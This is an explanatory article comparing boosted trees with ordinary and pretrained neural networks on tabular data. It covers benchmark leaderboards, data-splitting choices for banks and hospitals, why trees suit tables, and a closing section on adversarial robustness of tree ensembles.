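*When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues, 2023) compared 19 methods on 176 classification datasets. On many of these, the best tree model and the best network were almost equally accurate, or light tuning of a boosted model helped more than switching to a network. These results made the choice between trees and networks look less important. TabPFN, an early pretrained network, had the best average performance even though it could use only about 3,000 training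 rows.

### Pretrained networks on TabArena

A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on a very large number of tables, usually artificial ones. To make predictions for a new table, it takes both the labelled rows and the rows to be predicted as input, so the user doesn't train or tune anything.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a public leaderboard for comparing these models, designed to be updated as new ones appear. It uses 51 datasets, each with between 748 and 150,000 rows. The outcome is a category in 38 of them and a number in 13. The organisers repeatedly choose test rows at random, giving 816 splits in total. They tune the tree models and ordinary networks, and combine the predictions of several tuned versions into ensembles. When the leaderboard started in June 2025, boosted trees were still competitive, while pretrained networks did best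 on the smaller datasets.

TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. It compares every pair of models on each split, and the one with the lower error wins. The organisers fix a random forest with default settings at 1,000 points. A model that leads another by d points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons, so a 300-point lead means winning about 85 per cent of them.

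Pretrained models improved quickly in 2026. Earlier in the year, RealTabPFN-2.5 was the best pretrained model on the leaderboard, according to *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* (mindfulmodeler, 2026). In September, Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026) reported in *TabFM* that their Google model scored 233 points higher than RealTabPFN-2.5 on the classification datasets. Across all 51 datasets, TabFM scored 1,785, the highest score among the pretrained models they compared at default settings.

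TabFM lost its lead before the month ended. Jäger, Erickson and colleagues (2026) reported in *TabPFN-3.5* that two versions of their own model ranked above TabFM on the full benchmark, and that a third, faster version was level with it. The top of the leaderboard changed again in the autumn.

| Date of leaderboard | First | Elo | Second | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2026 | Kumo Tabular-L | 1,962 | LimiX-2 | 1,952 |
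| 16 November 2026 | LimiX-2-1016 | 1,998 | Kumo Tabular-L | 1,971 |
| 20 November 2026 | LimiX-2-1016 | 2,018 | Kumo Tabular-L | 1,996 |

The October figures come from *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026). The 16 November figures are calculated from the point gaps that *Seldon TFM family* (Neuralk-AI, 2026) reported for Neuralk-AI's own model, which came fourth. The 20 November figures come from *Tabra Blends* (Jia and Wang, 2026). The ratings shift slightly whenever new models join, so a model can gain points without improving.

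Amazon also claimed in November that one of its models led among single models. Kong (2026) described the model in *Mitra-v2*, on the company's science blog, on 10 November. Other models were in first place on the leaderboards of 16 and 20 November. Hugging Face's *mitra finetune* page gives a rating of 1,775 for a version of Mitra fine-tuned on each dataset, roughly 200 points below the leaders.

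Which pretrained model ranks first hardly matters for the comparison with trees, because the top two are much closer to each other than to the tree models. In October their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlapped almost completely, and each won about half of their matches against each other. Qu and colleagues found that the best tuned and ensembled trees scored more than 300 points below even the smallest of their three models, as did the best ordinary networks, meaning those trained from scratch on each dataset.

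### How large the lead is

An Elo rating reflects how often a model wins but not by how much, and TabFM's results show how widely the two can differ. The comparison here is with RealMLP, an ordinary network, because Kong and colleagues listed no single tree model among their top 12.

| | TabFM's lead over tuned RealMLP | Expected share of wins | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (38 datasets) | 332 points | 87% | 18% |
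| Regression (13 datasets) | 432 points | 92% | 4% |

On the regression datasets, TabFM would win more than nine in ten head-to-head comparisons, but its typical error is only 4 per cent lower. A bank predicting how much of a bad loan it will recover might not notice the difference. On classification, TabFM's lead in leaderboard points is smaller, but its error is 18 per cent lower, which could matter a lot. When using the leaderboard to choose a model, the errors are therefore worth checking as well as the ranks.

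Kumo Tabular-L leads the leaderboard of 99 methods in *TabAbax* (2026), but it is not the most accurate method for every dataset. Always choosing the most accurate method for each dataset would have given an error 4.4 per cent lower than Kumo Tabular-L's on average.

Part of the remaining error comes from the columns. Kong and colleagues tested a version of TabFM in which a language model writes new columns for each dataset. For a dataset of diabetic patients, the language model grouped detailed diagnosis codes into the broader chapters of the coding system. This version rated above plain TabFM by 172 points on classification and 337 on regression. Columns like these might help a boosted model too, so a hospital could try them before replacing its trees.

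### OmniTabBench

*OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), published in April, compared models on 3,030 datasets rather than 51. It collected 8,558 datasets from three public sources, screened them with a language model, then removed duplicates and tasks that were very easy or very hard. In random subsets of fewer than 50 datasets, the ranking of the models varied widely, and some tree models and ordinary networks occasionally ranked first by chance. This helps explain why earlier small studies disagreed.

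No family of models dominated. On the 1,815 datasets small enough for TabPFN's second version, TabPFN gave the best result on 34.5 per cent, an ordinary network on 33.9 per cent and boosted trees on 31.6 per cent. The other two families had more chances to win, because TabPFN was the only model of its kind, while there were three boosted-tree packages and at least as many ordinary networks. TabPFN also had the best average rank of any single model.

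The most accurate family also varied with the size and skew of the dataset. The datasets where TabPFN won averaged about 2,800 rows, compared with 6,100 for trees and 8,300 for ordinary networks. Trees did best where columns were strongly skewed, as incomes and account balances usually are.

The near-tie is of limited use to a bank or hospital choosing a model now. Jiang and colleagues left every model at its default settings and gave the boosted models only 100 trees. They also replaced missing numbers with averages and clipped extreme values before training, which removed two problems that trees handle well without help. Their version of TabPFN was several generations behind the models that led TabArena in November. The study provides stronger evidence that results depend on the dataset than that the three model families are equally good today.

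### Random, temporal and grouped splits

TabArena and OmniTabBench both choose their test rows at random. This measures how well a model predicts for rows from the same pool as its training data, but many models in banks and hospitals have to predict for cases from outside that pool, which is harder.

In a random split, every row has the same chance of becoming a test row. In a temporal split, the test rows come from a later period than the training rows. A lender might train on loans from 2021 to 2024 and test on loans from 2025. In a grouped split, all the rows from one hospital, customer or other group go into either the training set or the test set. A developer with data from seven hospitals might train on five and test on the other two.

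The right way to split a table into training and test data depends on how the model will be used, so the same table can need different splits. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of card transactions. An investigator looking for fraud among past transactions can test a model on a random sample, because the model will be used on that same historical pool. A bank that wants to block fraud as it happens needs a temporal split, because a random split would let the model learn from transactions made after the ones it is tested on.

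Splitting the data the wrong way can change the models' ranking as well as their scores. When Purucker and colleagues replaced grouped splits with random ones on two datasets, the new rankings matched the old ones only loosely (rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.60, where 1 means the same order).

### BeyondArena

*Beyond IID* introduced BeyondArena, which is the most useful benchmark for banks and hospitals because it includes all three kinds of split. ("IID" means that the rows of data are independent and come from one source.) Purucker and colleagues reviewed 1,128 datasets by hand and kept 142, each with about 100 to a million training rows. Of these, 103 have random splits, 21 have temporal splits and 18 have grouped splits.

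The study compared 11 models. Three were pretrained networks (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT). The other eight were XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, two kinds of randomised forest, a linear model and two ordinary networks (RealMLP and TabM). The researchers tried 25 random settings for each tuned model and combined the tuned versions into ensembles. They used the pretrained networks as they were, without fine-tuning.

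The pretrained networks did significantly better than all the alternatives on half of the datasets. On another 20 per cent, at least one pretrained network matched the best alternative. The alternatives clearly won on the remaining 42 datasets, about 30 per cent. These figures compare the best member of each family, identified after the results were known, and someone choosing a model in advance would not know which member that is. The most successful single model, TabICLv2, came first on 19 per cent of datasets.

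The pretrained networks fell behind on large tables, grouped splits, temporal splits, tables with many columns, and tables containing a category with more than 50 values. These conditions overlap. For example, 57 per cent of the temporal datasets have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8 per cent of the rest. In a linear model that predicted the rank of the best pretrained network from all the conditions together, only two had a significant effect: more than 100,000 training rows, and a grouped split.

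The finding that pretrained networks do worse on large tables looks solid. Two of the three networks did not run on these tables, and the authors filled the gaps with the scores of a default random forest, which might have made the networks look weaker than they are. To check, they looked separately at the 22 largest datasets using only two models that could run on them, TabICLv2 and the newer TabPFN-3. Both were still far behind.

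The evidence on grouped splits is weaker because there are only 18 such datasets and the results depend on how the data is prepared. Where each row has its own outcome, the column that identifies the group was removed so that models could not memorise it. Leaving it in changed the models' ranking considerably, with a rank correlation of 0.43 between the two rankings. TabPFN-2.6 improved substantially without the paper's special preparation of grouped data, and the paper acknowledges that its main results understate the model's performance.

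The analysis also doesn't show that temporal splits are harmless for pretrained networks. If 57 per cent of the 21 temporal datasets are large, only nine are not, which is too few to estimate the effect of time alone with much confidence.

Newer models have narrowed some of these gaps. Qu and colleagues ran Kumo Tabular-L on BeyondArena in October, and its ranks in the harder parts of the benchmark follow the same pattern.

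| Part of BeyondArena | Datasets | Rank of Kumo Tabular-L | Models ahead of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 142 | 1 | none |
| Temporal splits | 21 | 3 | TabPFN-3.5, by 3 points, and one other |
| Grouped splits | 18 | 4 | tuned RealMLP, TabM and LightGBM |
| More than 100,000 training rows | 22 | 9 | TabPFN-3.5 and seven tuned networks and tree ensembles |

Two of the three models ahead on grouped splits are ordinary neural networks, and networks are also among those ahead on large tables. A large table is therefore a reason for caution about pretrained networks, but it doesn't determine whether trees or a network trained from scratch would be the better choice. A bank with a million loans would have to tune both and compare them.

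### Large lenders and new hospitals

A national lender can have more than 100,000 past loans, and card-fraud models may learn from many millions of transactions. Boosted models train on every row, but pretrained networks have trouble at this scale because they take the training rows as input and their developers pretrained them on smaller tables. TabFM's pretraining used at most 16,384 rows at a time, and Kumo Tabular's used at most 60,000. For larger tables, Kumo averages several predictions, each based on a sample of up to 200,000 rows.

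Pretrained networks have their clearest advantage on tables with a few thousand rows or fewer. A small lender, or a large one starting a new product, may have only that many loans with known outcomes. A single hospital that wants to predict a rare complication may have only a few hundred cases.

Moving a model between hospitals is a grouped problem. The second hospital may order creatinine tests for different reasons, use other ward names and treat older patients. A random split would put patients from each hospital in both the training and test data, so a model could do well by learning each hospital's habits. A developer who plans to sell a warning score to new hospitals should test it on hospitals left out of the training data. BeyondArena suggests that a tuned boosted model or ordinary network may beat a pretrained one in such a test. But its grouped datasets come from many fields, and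 some are about choosing the fastest algorithm for a computing problem, so this is only indirect evidence about hospitals.

The temporal split is usually more relevant for lenders because they always lend to future applicants. Under US guidance on model risk, banks are already expected to test on a later period, so a bank that follows the guidance will have the right test set. In the October results, pretrained networks ranked at or near the top on temporal splits, but a large bank's loan data would combine a temporal split with a large table.

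### Who runs the benchmarks

Several people who maintain these leaderboards also build models that appear on them. *Beyond IID* has two authors who helped develop TabPFN-2.6 and two others who helped develop TabICLv2. Four of its authors have ties to Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN. mindfulmodeler sees no sign of anything improper in TabArena but would prefer an independent referee.

The BeyondArena findings that matter most here are easier to believe because they count against the authors' own pretrained models. One author also helped create RealMLP, one of the strongest rivals. The code and data are public, so anyone can repeat the tests.

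Developers can also tailor a model to a benchmark without meaning to. Qu and colleagues used parts of TabArena and BeyondArena to guide their design decisions. Their model also came first on five benchmarks they had not used this way, which suggests its lead is mostly real.

### Tests on health and credit data

General benchmarks mix medical and financial tables with data on unrelated subjects, such as aircraft wings and online shops. Fewer results come from healthcare and finance alone, and most of those are from small tables.

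For classification, many of these tests use AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *RAD-TFM* (2026) lists AUCs for several biomedical datasets. Of the four below, two use gene activity to identify types of tumour, and two are versions of a small set of heart scans that its creators had converted to numbers.

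| Dataset | TabPFN | CatBoost | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours: breast or omentum | 0.914 | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.866 |
| Tumours: colon or other | 0.918 | 0.941 | 0.932 | 0.912 |
| Heart scans, version 1 | 0.852 | 0.844 | 0.809 | 0.780 |
| Heart scans, version 2 | 0.935 | 0.950 | 0.924 | 0.928 |

TabPFN leads on two of these and CatBoost on the other two. CatBoost beats XGBoost on all four, by up to 0.035, so the choice of tree package can matter as much as the choice between trees and a network. The heart data include so few patients that differences of one or two hundredths could easily be due to chance.

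Pretrained networks have a clearer lead on TabBench-Bio, a benchmark of biomedical tables with thousands of columns and, in its standard setting, only 100 training rows. Neuralk-AI reports that on 13 November Kumo Tabular-L led with 1,240 points, against 1,000 for a default random forest, and that the default tree models were all outside the top ten. Tables like these are typical of laboratory research. A hospital's patient records usually have far more rows and far fewer columns, so the result is weak evidence of which model would work best for a ward's early warning score.

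In finance, Neuralk-AI tested its model Seldon on TabArena's eight financial datasets. Seldon ranked in the top three on six and first on two. One of those two, a well-known set of 1,000 German loan applicants, is too small to separate good models reliably. If a third of the applicants serve as test rows and 100 of those are bad risks, an AUC of 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.03. Testing two models on the same applicants makes the comparison more precise, but repeated splits still reuse the same 1,000 people.

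On the company's own benchmark of 22 financial datasets, another of its models, Seldon+, ranked first of 15. Seldon+ is available only as an online service, and CatBoost was the only boosted-tree model in the comparison. A second set of tests, on industrial uses including credit, leaves out datasets on which boosted trees already score close to the maximum. That is reasonable for a company looking for places to improve on trees, but it excludes cases where a lender would gain nothing by switching. None of these tests uses later loans as the test set, so they don't show how the models would perform on a lender's future applicants.

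### What a difference in AUC means for a lender

Differences in AUC are hard to picture. Suppose a lender has 100,000 loans, of which 5,000 will default. Its current model has an AUC of 0.80, and a new one has an AUC of 0.82. The lender sets each model's threshold so that it wrongly flags 10 per cent of the loans that will not default, or 9,500 loans.

The AUC alone doesn't determine how many defaults each model catches, because it averages over all thresholds. A common simplification is to assume that the scores of good and bad loans follow two bell curves of equal width. The AUC then determines the distance between the curves, which determines the share of defaults above a given threshold.

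| AUC | Share of defaults caught | Defaults caught | Defaults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.800 | 46.4% | 2,318 | 2,682 |
| 0.805 | 47.4% | 2,369 | 2,631 |
| 0.820 | 50.5% | 2,526 | 2,474 |

Moving from 0.80 to 0.82 catches about 208 more defaults with no increase in false alarms. If each default costs the lender $5,000, that saves about $1 million, which would probably pay for a new model. A gain of 0.005 catches about 51 more defaults, which might not cover the cost of validating and installing one. If the model instead predicted sudden deterioration in hospital patients, catching 51 more cases could be reason enough to switch.

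Real scores for defaulters and non-defaulters rarely follow two neat bell curves, so two models with the same AUC can catch different numbers of defaults at the threshold a lender uses. The lender should therefore count the defaults each model catches at that threshold.

### Cost and speed

The most accurate model does not always need the least computation, and trees and pretrained networks differ in how much they need for training and for prediction. Tuning a boosted model takes many training runs. In BeyondArena, trying 25 settings with eight-fold cross-validation means fitting 200 models for each split of a typical dataset. A pretrained network skips that search, and Purucker and colleagues found that it needed much less computation for training than tuned models did, but more for prediction.

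Prediction time also varies greatly among the pretrained networks. In Jia and Wang's figures for TabArena, Kumo Tabular-L typically takes 0.34 seconds to predict 1,000 rows and the full LimiX-2-1016 takes 8.4 seconds, though on different hardware. At those speeds, a bank that rescores a million customers every night would need about six minutes with Kumo and two hours and 20 minutes with LimiX. A boosted model of 500 trees could score them all in seconds on an ordinary multi-core processor.

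Jia and Wang also found that extra accuracy does not always take more time. They averaged a reduced version of Kumo with a small part of LimiX. The blend rated 45 points higher than the full LimiX and took 98 per cent less total time for training and prediction. The two models make different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

Memory can be a tighter limit than time. According to Qu and colleagues, a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory can run Kumo Tabular-L with 100,000 training rows if the table has 100 columns, but with only 20,000 if it has 500. At 500 columns, 200,000 rows require an expensive 80-gigabyte data-centre processor. A hospital that rescores a few hundred ward patients every hour would get results within seconds from either kind of model, but it might have to buy or rent a graphics processor to run the network.

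## Why trees suit many tables

Many rules can fit the same rows, so every learning method has to favour some rules over others. This built-in preference is called an inductive bias. A tree favours rules that test one column at a time and jump at a threshold, whereas an ordinary neural network favours smooth functions of weighted sums of all the columns. If the patterns in real tables tend to be of the first kind, trees should need less data to learn them.

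Grinsztajn and colleagues tested this by altering their benchmark datasets to see which models lost accuracy. Alongside tree models, they used two neural networks. One was a Resnet, a plain network with shortcuts between its layers, and the other was FT-Transformer, which converts each column into its own list of numbers and then combines the lists.

### Jumps at a threshold

Suppose a hospital refers every patient whose creatinine reaches 1.5 mg/dL to a kidney specialist, and the referral cuts the risk of readmission from 20 to 12 per cent. A tree can represent that drop with one split, while a network has to approximate it with a steep ramp. If the ramp runs from 1.49 to 1.51, the risk falls there by 400 percentage points per mg/dL. If the risk changes by about 10 points per mg/dL elsewhere, the ramp is about 40 times as steep as the rest of the curve.

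A network with large enough weights can produce such a ramp, but training is slow to reach those weights. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) showed that networks learn broad, gradual patterns faster than patterns that change over short distances.

Grinsztajn and colleagues tested whether real tables contain sharp patterns by smoothing the training outcomes. They replaced each row's outcome with a weighted average over all the rows, giving nearby rows the most weight, and left the test outcomes unchanged. A setting called the length-scale controls the amount of smoothing. In the creatinine example, with patients spread evenly, a patient exactly at the threshold would get a risk of 16 per cent, and a patient one length-scale above it would get 13.3 per cent instead of 12.

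Mild blurring clearly reduced the accuracy of the tree models but barely affected the networks. The trees had therefore learned sharp patterns that also held in new rows, and the networks had mostly missed them.

For example, on a dataset called *electricity*, a random forest reached 85 per cent accuracy and a network 80 per cent, using only the two most important columns and default settings. The forest had learned irregular patterns along the date column. Grinsztajn and colleagues found it hard, though not impossible, to get a network to do the same by changing its settings.

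That example depends on the random split. In a temporal split, every test row would fall after the last date threshold, where the output is constant, so the irregular patterns would be useless. A jump caused by a legal or clinical rule, by contrast, lasts as long as the rule does.

### Useless columns

A lender that buys outside data on its applicants may end up with dozens of columns that don't help predict default. A tree uses one of these columns only when splitting on it happens to give the largest gain.

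With very few rows, a useless column often gives the best split by chance. On the six loans from the first section, the best split on debt ratio had a gain of 0.514. A column of random numbers has a 2 in 15 chance of beating that, and with ten such columns, the chance that at least one does is 76 per cent. With 600 loans in the same proportions, the gain from debt ratio rises to about 131, while the gain from a random column rarely exceeds about 6. Trees are therefore better at ignoring useless columns near the top, where each split uses many rows, than near the leaves, where each uses few.

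A plain network starts with random weights on every column, including the useless ones. Training has to push the weights on the useless columns towards zero, and chance correlations in a small dataset make that harder.

Grinsztajn and colleagues found that removing the less important half of the columns hardly changed a boosted model's accuracy. A model trained only on the removed columns did poorly, which suggests that most of them were useless rather than duplicates of better ones. Removing such columns narrowed the gap between the Resnet and the tree models, and adding columns of random numbers widened it. Useless columns hurt FT-Transformer less than the Resnet, so this is a weakness of plain networks rather than of all networks.

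In a more extreme case from particle physics, Finke, Hein and colleagues (*Back to the Roots*, 2023) searched for 772 unusual events among about 120,000 ordinary simulated collisions, using four informative columns. They scored each model by the share of unusual events it kept, divided by the square root of the share of ordinary events it kept. Random selection scores at most 1.

The boosted trees scored up to 15. With five added columns of random numbers, the network's best score was below 4, while the trees still did clearly better than random selection with 50 such columns. The training labels showed only which of two samples each event came from, not whether it was unusual. Card fraud is also rare, but a bank usually has better labels.

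### Mixing the columns

The third experiment rotated the data, which means replacing the columns with weighted mixtures of them that preserve the distances between rows. For example, rotating two columns a and b by 45 degrees gives (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. This loses no information, but neither new column has a simple meaning such as "age" or "debt ratio".

Suppose a lender records applicants' debt ratio and years of credit history, rescaled to comparable units, and the two are unrelated and bell-shaped. If the applicants who default are exactly those with an above-average debt ratio, one split classifies everyone correctly. Rotating the data by 45 degrees replaces the original columns with two mixtures of debt ratio and credit history. The boundary between defaulters and non-defaulters then runs diagonally across the new columns, and the best single split classifies only 75 per cent of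 applicants correctly. A tree can approximate the diagonal only with a staircase of many splits.

Rotating the features doesn't affect a plain network, because its first layer computes weighted sums and can undo the rotation with different weights. When Grinsztajn and colleagues applied random rotations to their datasets, the Resnet kept its accuracy and every other model lost some. This reversed the ranking, so that both networks beat the tree models and the Resnet beat FT-Transformer.

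This also helps explain why useless columns hurt plain networks. In 2004 Andrew Ng proved that, for any learning method that rotation does not affect, the number of training rows needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. Intuitively, such a method does not treat the original columns as special, so it has to learn them from the data before it can discard the useless ones.

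Principal component analysis, a common way to compress or disguise data, rotates the columns, so a bank that applies it before training boosted trees may lose one of their main advantages.

*TabPFN* (2022), which introduced the first version of that pretrained network, repeated the tests on useless columns and rotation. Rotation hurt LightGBM most, TabPFN slightly and a simple network not at all. Adding useless columns hurt both networks but hardly affected LightGBM. The researchers did not tune the models they compared with TabPFN, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

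### Networks built for tables

If these explanations are right, a network that handles sharp patterns and treats each column separately should perform as well as trees. Several later designs do this, some intentionally.

One approach is to expand each number into several numbers (an embedding) before the network mixes the columns. *On Embeddings for Numerical Features in Tabular Deep Learning* (2022) describes a version that uses sines and cosines with learned frequencies. At a frequency of 10, raising a debt ratio from 0.30 to 0.35 flips the cosine from 1 to −1, so later layers can respond sharply to the change without extreme weights. Because each column is expanded separately, rotating the data would also now change the network's results. Grinsztajn and colleagues suspected that this was a large part of the benefit, since very different kinds of embedding all seemed to help.

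Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart (2024), in *Better by Default*, combined many such changes in RealMLP, a plain network with three hidden layers. It gives each numerical column its own small embedding based on cosines. A scaling layer multiplies each column by a learned number, which makes it easier to reduce the influence of useless columns. RealMLP also smoothly compresses extreme values into the range from −3 to 3. For example, an income 20 interquartile ranges above the median becomes 2.97, so one very rich applicant cannot dominate training.

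RealMLP's default settings were chosen on 118 datasets and tested on 90 others, where its average error was lower than that of boosted trees. On Grinsztajn and colleagues' benchmark, it matched CatBoost for regression but did worse for classification. The trees also compared better with RealMLP when scored by AUC, which many lenders use, than when scored by accuracy.

RealMLP's success only partly confirms the explanation. Holzmüller and colleagues found that changes outside the architecture, such as preprocessing and the training schedule, mattered at least as much as changes to it. Some of the earlier gap may therefore have come from poor training recipes.

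*TabM* (Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko, 2024) improves plain networks in another way, by packing 32 networks into one and averaging their predictions. The 32 networks share most of their weights, and each has a small set of its own numbers that rescale a layer's inputs and outputs. In a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, each extra network adds 768 numbers to the 65,536 shared weights. The combined model was also more accurate when its networks shared weights than when they were fully separate.

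Each member of TabM is weak and overfits on its own, but the average of their predictions is strong. Gorishniy and colleagues found TabM competitive with boosted trees on 46 datasets, nine of which had realistic splits, such as by time. The most important extra numbers were those that rescale each input before the first layer mixes them. A version with only those numbers did slightly better than an early version with the full set.

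Grinsztajn and colleagues noted that the best models for tables were ensembles of trees, and judged the trees to be the decisive part. TabM suggests that they may have underestimated the value of averaging. But averaging does not fully fix plain networks. Finke and colleagues averaged 50 training runs of their network, and five random columns still ruined its performance.

### A harder test of the smoothness explanation

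*MultiTab* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on 196 datasets. It measured how irregular each dataset was, meaning how abruptly the outcome changes when the inputs change a little. It scaled the errors on each dataset so that the best model got 0 and the worst got 1.

| Model | Average error, regular datasets | Average error, irregular datasets |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.199 | 0.309 |
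| Plain network | 0.395 | 0.497 |
| Network with embeddings for categories and numbers | 0.264 | 0.391 |
| ModernNCA | 0.194 | 0.272 |

XGBoost's lead over the plain network was almost the same on regular datasets (0.196) as on irregular ones (0.188), which suggests that sharp patterns are not the main reason trees do well. The network with embeddings, including periodic ones for numbers, did much worse on irregular data. ModernNCA, a network that predicts from similar training rows, had the lowest average error in both groups, although its lead over boosted trees was not statistically significant.

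These results weaken the smoothness explanation but do not refute it. The regular and irregular datasets may differ in other ways, and the scores depend on which models are in the comparison. The blurring experiment is better evidence of cause because it changed one thing and kept the datasets the same.

### Learning the assumptions from artificial tables

Pretrained networks can learn suitable assumptions from their training tables. *TabICL* (2025), for instance, uses tree-based models to generate 30 per cent of its artificial training tables, because trees do well on real ones. *Fine-tuned In-Context Learning Transformers are Excellent Tabular Data Classifiers* (2024) reports that pretrained networks fine-tuned on a dataset can draw complex, tree-like decision boundaries, and shows an example on the *electricity* dataset.

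The clearest progress is in handling useless columns. The first version of TabPFN handled them badly, which its developers attributed to the artificial tables it was trained on, since few of those columns were useless. *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models* (Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 42 real datasets, adding up to seven shuffled columns for each original one. With seven added, the second version typically lost only 0.0014 in R², the share of variation in the outcome that a model explains. TabDPT, which merges each row into a single representation, lost 0.0713.

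TabPFN and TabDPT differ in many ways, so Zhao and colleagues also trained two small networks on the same artificial tasks. One kept the columns separate, and the other merged them. The network that kept them separate came much closer to the best possible predictions when only one of 20 columns mattered, but the two did almost equally well when all the columns mattered. Keeping columns separate therefore helps when a model has to learn which columns are irrelevant.

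Trees' advantage on tables thus seems to have come largely from assumptions that suit tables, and networks can acquire these through their design or pretraining. Networks may still handle sharp jumps less well than trees do. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, the paper on TabPFN's second version, says that CatBoost or XGBoost would probably do better on very jagged regression problems, though newer networks have since overtaken that version.

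### What the experiments left out

Grinsztajn and colleagues ran their three experiments under conditions unlike those in most banks and hospitals. They used only classification datasets with numerical columns, removed missing values and split the rows at random. They also kept equal numbers of positive and negative cases, whereas loan defaults are rare. For the blurring test, they kept only each dataset's five most important columns. The experiments therefore cannot show how much of a tree model's advantage on a real loan table comes from its handling of missing values, categories or rare outcomes.

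They could also have missed an advantage of trees on skewed data. Before training the networks, Grinsztajn and colleagues reshaped every column into a bell curve, which removed the difficulty that skew causes for networks but not for trees. McElfresh and colleagues found that boosted trees did better relative to networks on datasets with skewed columns or many extreme values.

The effect of dataset size is also unclear. When Grinsztajn and colleagues raised the limit on training rows from 10,000 to 50,000 within the same datasets, the gap between trees and networks usually narrowed, but very few of their datasets were large enough for this test. McElfresh and colleagues found instead that boosted trees did comparatively better on larger datasets, but they were comparing different datasets, which may vary in more than size.

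## Robustness to deliberately altered inputs

The sharp jumps that help trees fit tables also let a small change in one column move a prediction a long way. Someone who wants a different decision can look for such a jump and alter an input just enough to cross it, which produces an adversarial example. (Tampering with the training data is a separate threat, because it changes the model itself.)

### How gradients help attack and defend networks

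With a neural network, the search is easy because the input gradient shows which way to move every column at once. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x),

where x is the row, L is the loss and ε is the largest change allowed in any column. The attack adds ε to each column where the loss would rise and subtracts ε where it would fall. A stronger version, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and pulls the row back into the allowed range after each one.

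Developers use the same search to strengthen a network. In adversarial training, the program alters each training row to make the loss as large as possible, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered rows. In symbols, it looks for

min over θ of Σ [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ],

where θ stands for the weights, δ for the change to a row and y for its true outcome.

The gradient of a boosted model's loss with respect to its input, ∂L/∂x, is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient-based attack returns the original row, and adversarial training based on it would only repeat ordinary training. The same is true of the trees that Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2023) train by gradient descent in *GRANDE*, because the finished trees still have hard thresholds.

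### Two trees and one applicant

Suppose a lender's model has two trees with one test each. One tests the debt ratio, and the other tests credit utilisation, the share of available credit that the applicant already uses. A debt ratio under 0.35 adds −0.9 to the score, and anything higher adds +0.6. Utilisation under 0.50 adds −0.4, and anything higher adds +0.7. The lender declines applicants with a positive score.

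| | Utilisation under 0.50 | Utilisation 0.50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio under 0.35 | −1.3 (approve) | −0.2 (approve) |
| Debt ratio 0.35 or more | +0.2 (decline) | +1.3 (decline) |

An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.30 and utilisation of 0.48 scores −1.3. The utilisation threshold is nearer, at 0.02 away, but crossing it alone raises the score only to −0.2, and the lender still approves. Crossing the debt-ratio threshold, 0.05 away, raises the score to +0.2, and the lender declines. The smallest change that flips the decision is therefore 0.05, measured by the largest shift in any one feature. The gradient is zero for both features, so it doesn't indicate that a small change can flip the decision or how large that change must be.

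The same thresholds also let a small change turn a refusal into an approval, which is the outcome most applicants want. Someone with a debt ratio of 0.36 and utilisation of 0.48 scores +0.2 and is refused, but would get the loan by lowering the debt ratio by slightly more than 0.01.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested models that detect phishing and network intrusions. An attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs rarely succeeded against XGBoost, but a random search that used only the model's scores succeeded easily.

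### Finding the smallest change exactly

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, showed how to find the smallest decision-flipping change with an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each test in the model becomes a variable that is 1 if the test is true and 0 if not. In the two-tree example, let p be 1 when the debt ratio is under 0.35 and q be 1 when utilisation is under 0.50. The score is then

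1.3 − 1.5p − 1.1q.

With p = 1, the score can reach at most −0.2, so a solver has to set p to 0, which requires a shift of 0.05. For larger models, the program also needs rules that keep the tests consistent. For example, a debt ratio under 0.35 must also count as under 0.40, and each row must reach exactly one leaf per tree.

Kantchelian and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. They started with a standard logic puzzle, which asks whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, and turned each clause into a tree. The tree adds 1 to the score if its clause holds and otherwise subtracts the total number of clauses. One broken clause makes the score negative, so the score can be positive only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method that worked for every tree model would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

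Real models are often much easier to check for robustness than the worst case. In principle, 500 trees with 64 leaves each have about 10^903 combinations of leaves, but a small change to one row doesn't affect most trees' outputs. If the change can move the row to a second leaf in only 20 of the trees, there are at most about a million combinations, and many of those are impossible because their leaves require conflicting input values. Checking gets harder with more trees, deeper trees and larger allowed changes.

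Monotonic constraints can remove the difficulty. If the score never falls as any of the changeable columns rises, it is highest when all of them are at their allowed maximum, so one prediction is enough to check the whole range. The two-tree model has this property. To check all changes up to 0.04, the lender only needs to score an applicant once, with the changeable columns at 0.34 and 0.52. The score is −0.2, which proves that no change within that limit leads to a refusal.

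Kantchelian and colleagues used their method to compare several kinds of model on images of handwritten 2s and 6s. Boosted trees and random forests were the least robust, despite being about as accurate as a neural network. The comparison slightly favoured the network, because the solver found the smallest change that would make the trees misclassify an image, while the gradient search used on the network could have missed smaller changes. However, another non-linear model that the solver could handle exactly was about as robust as the network, so the trees probably were less robust on these images.

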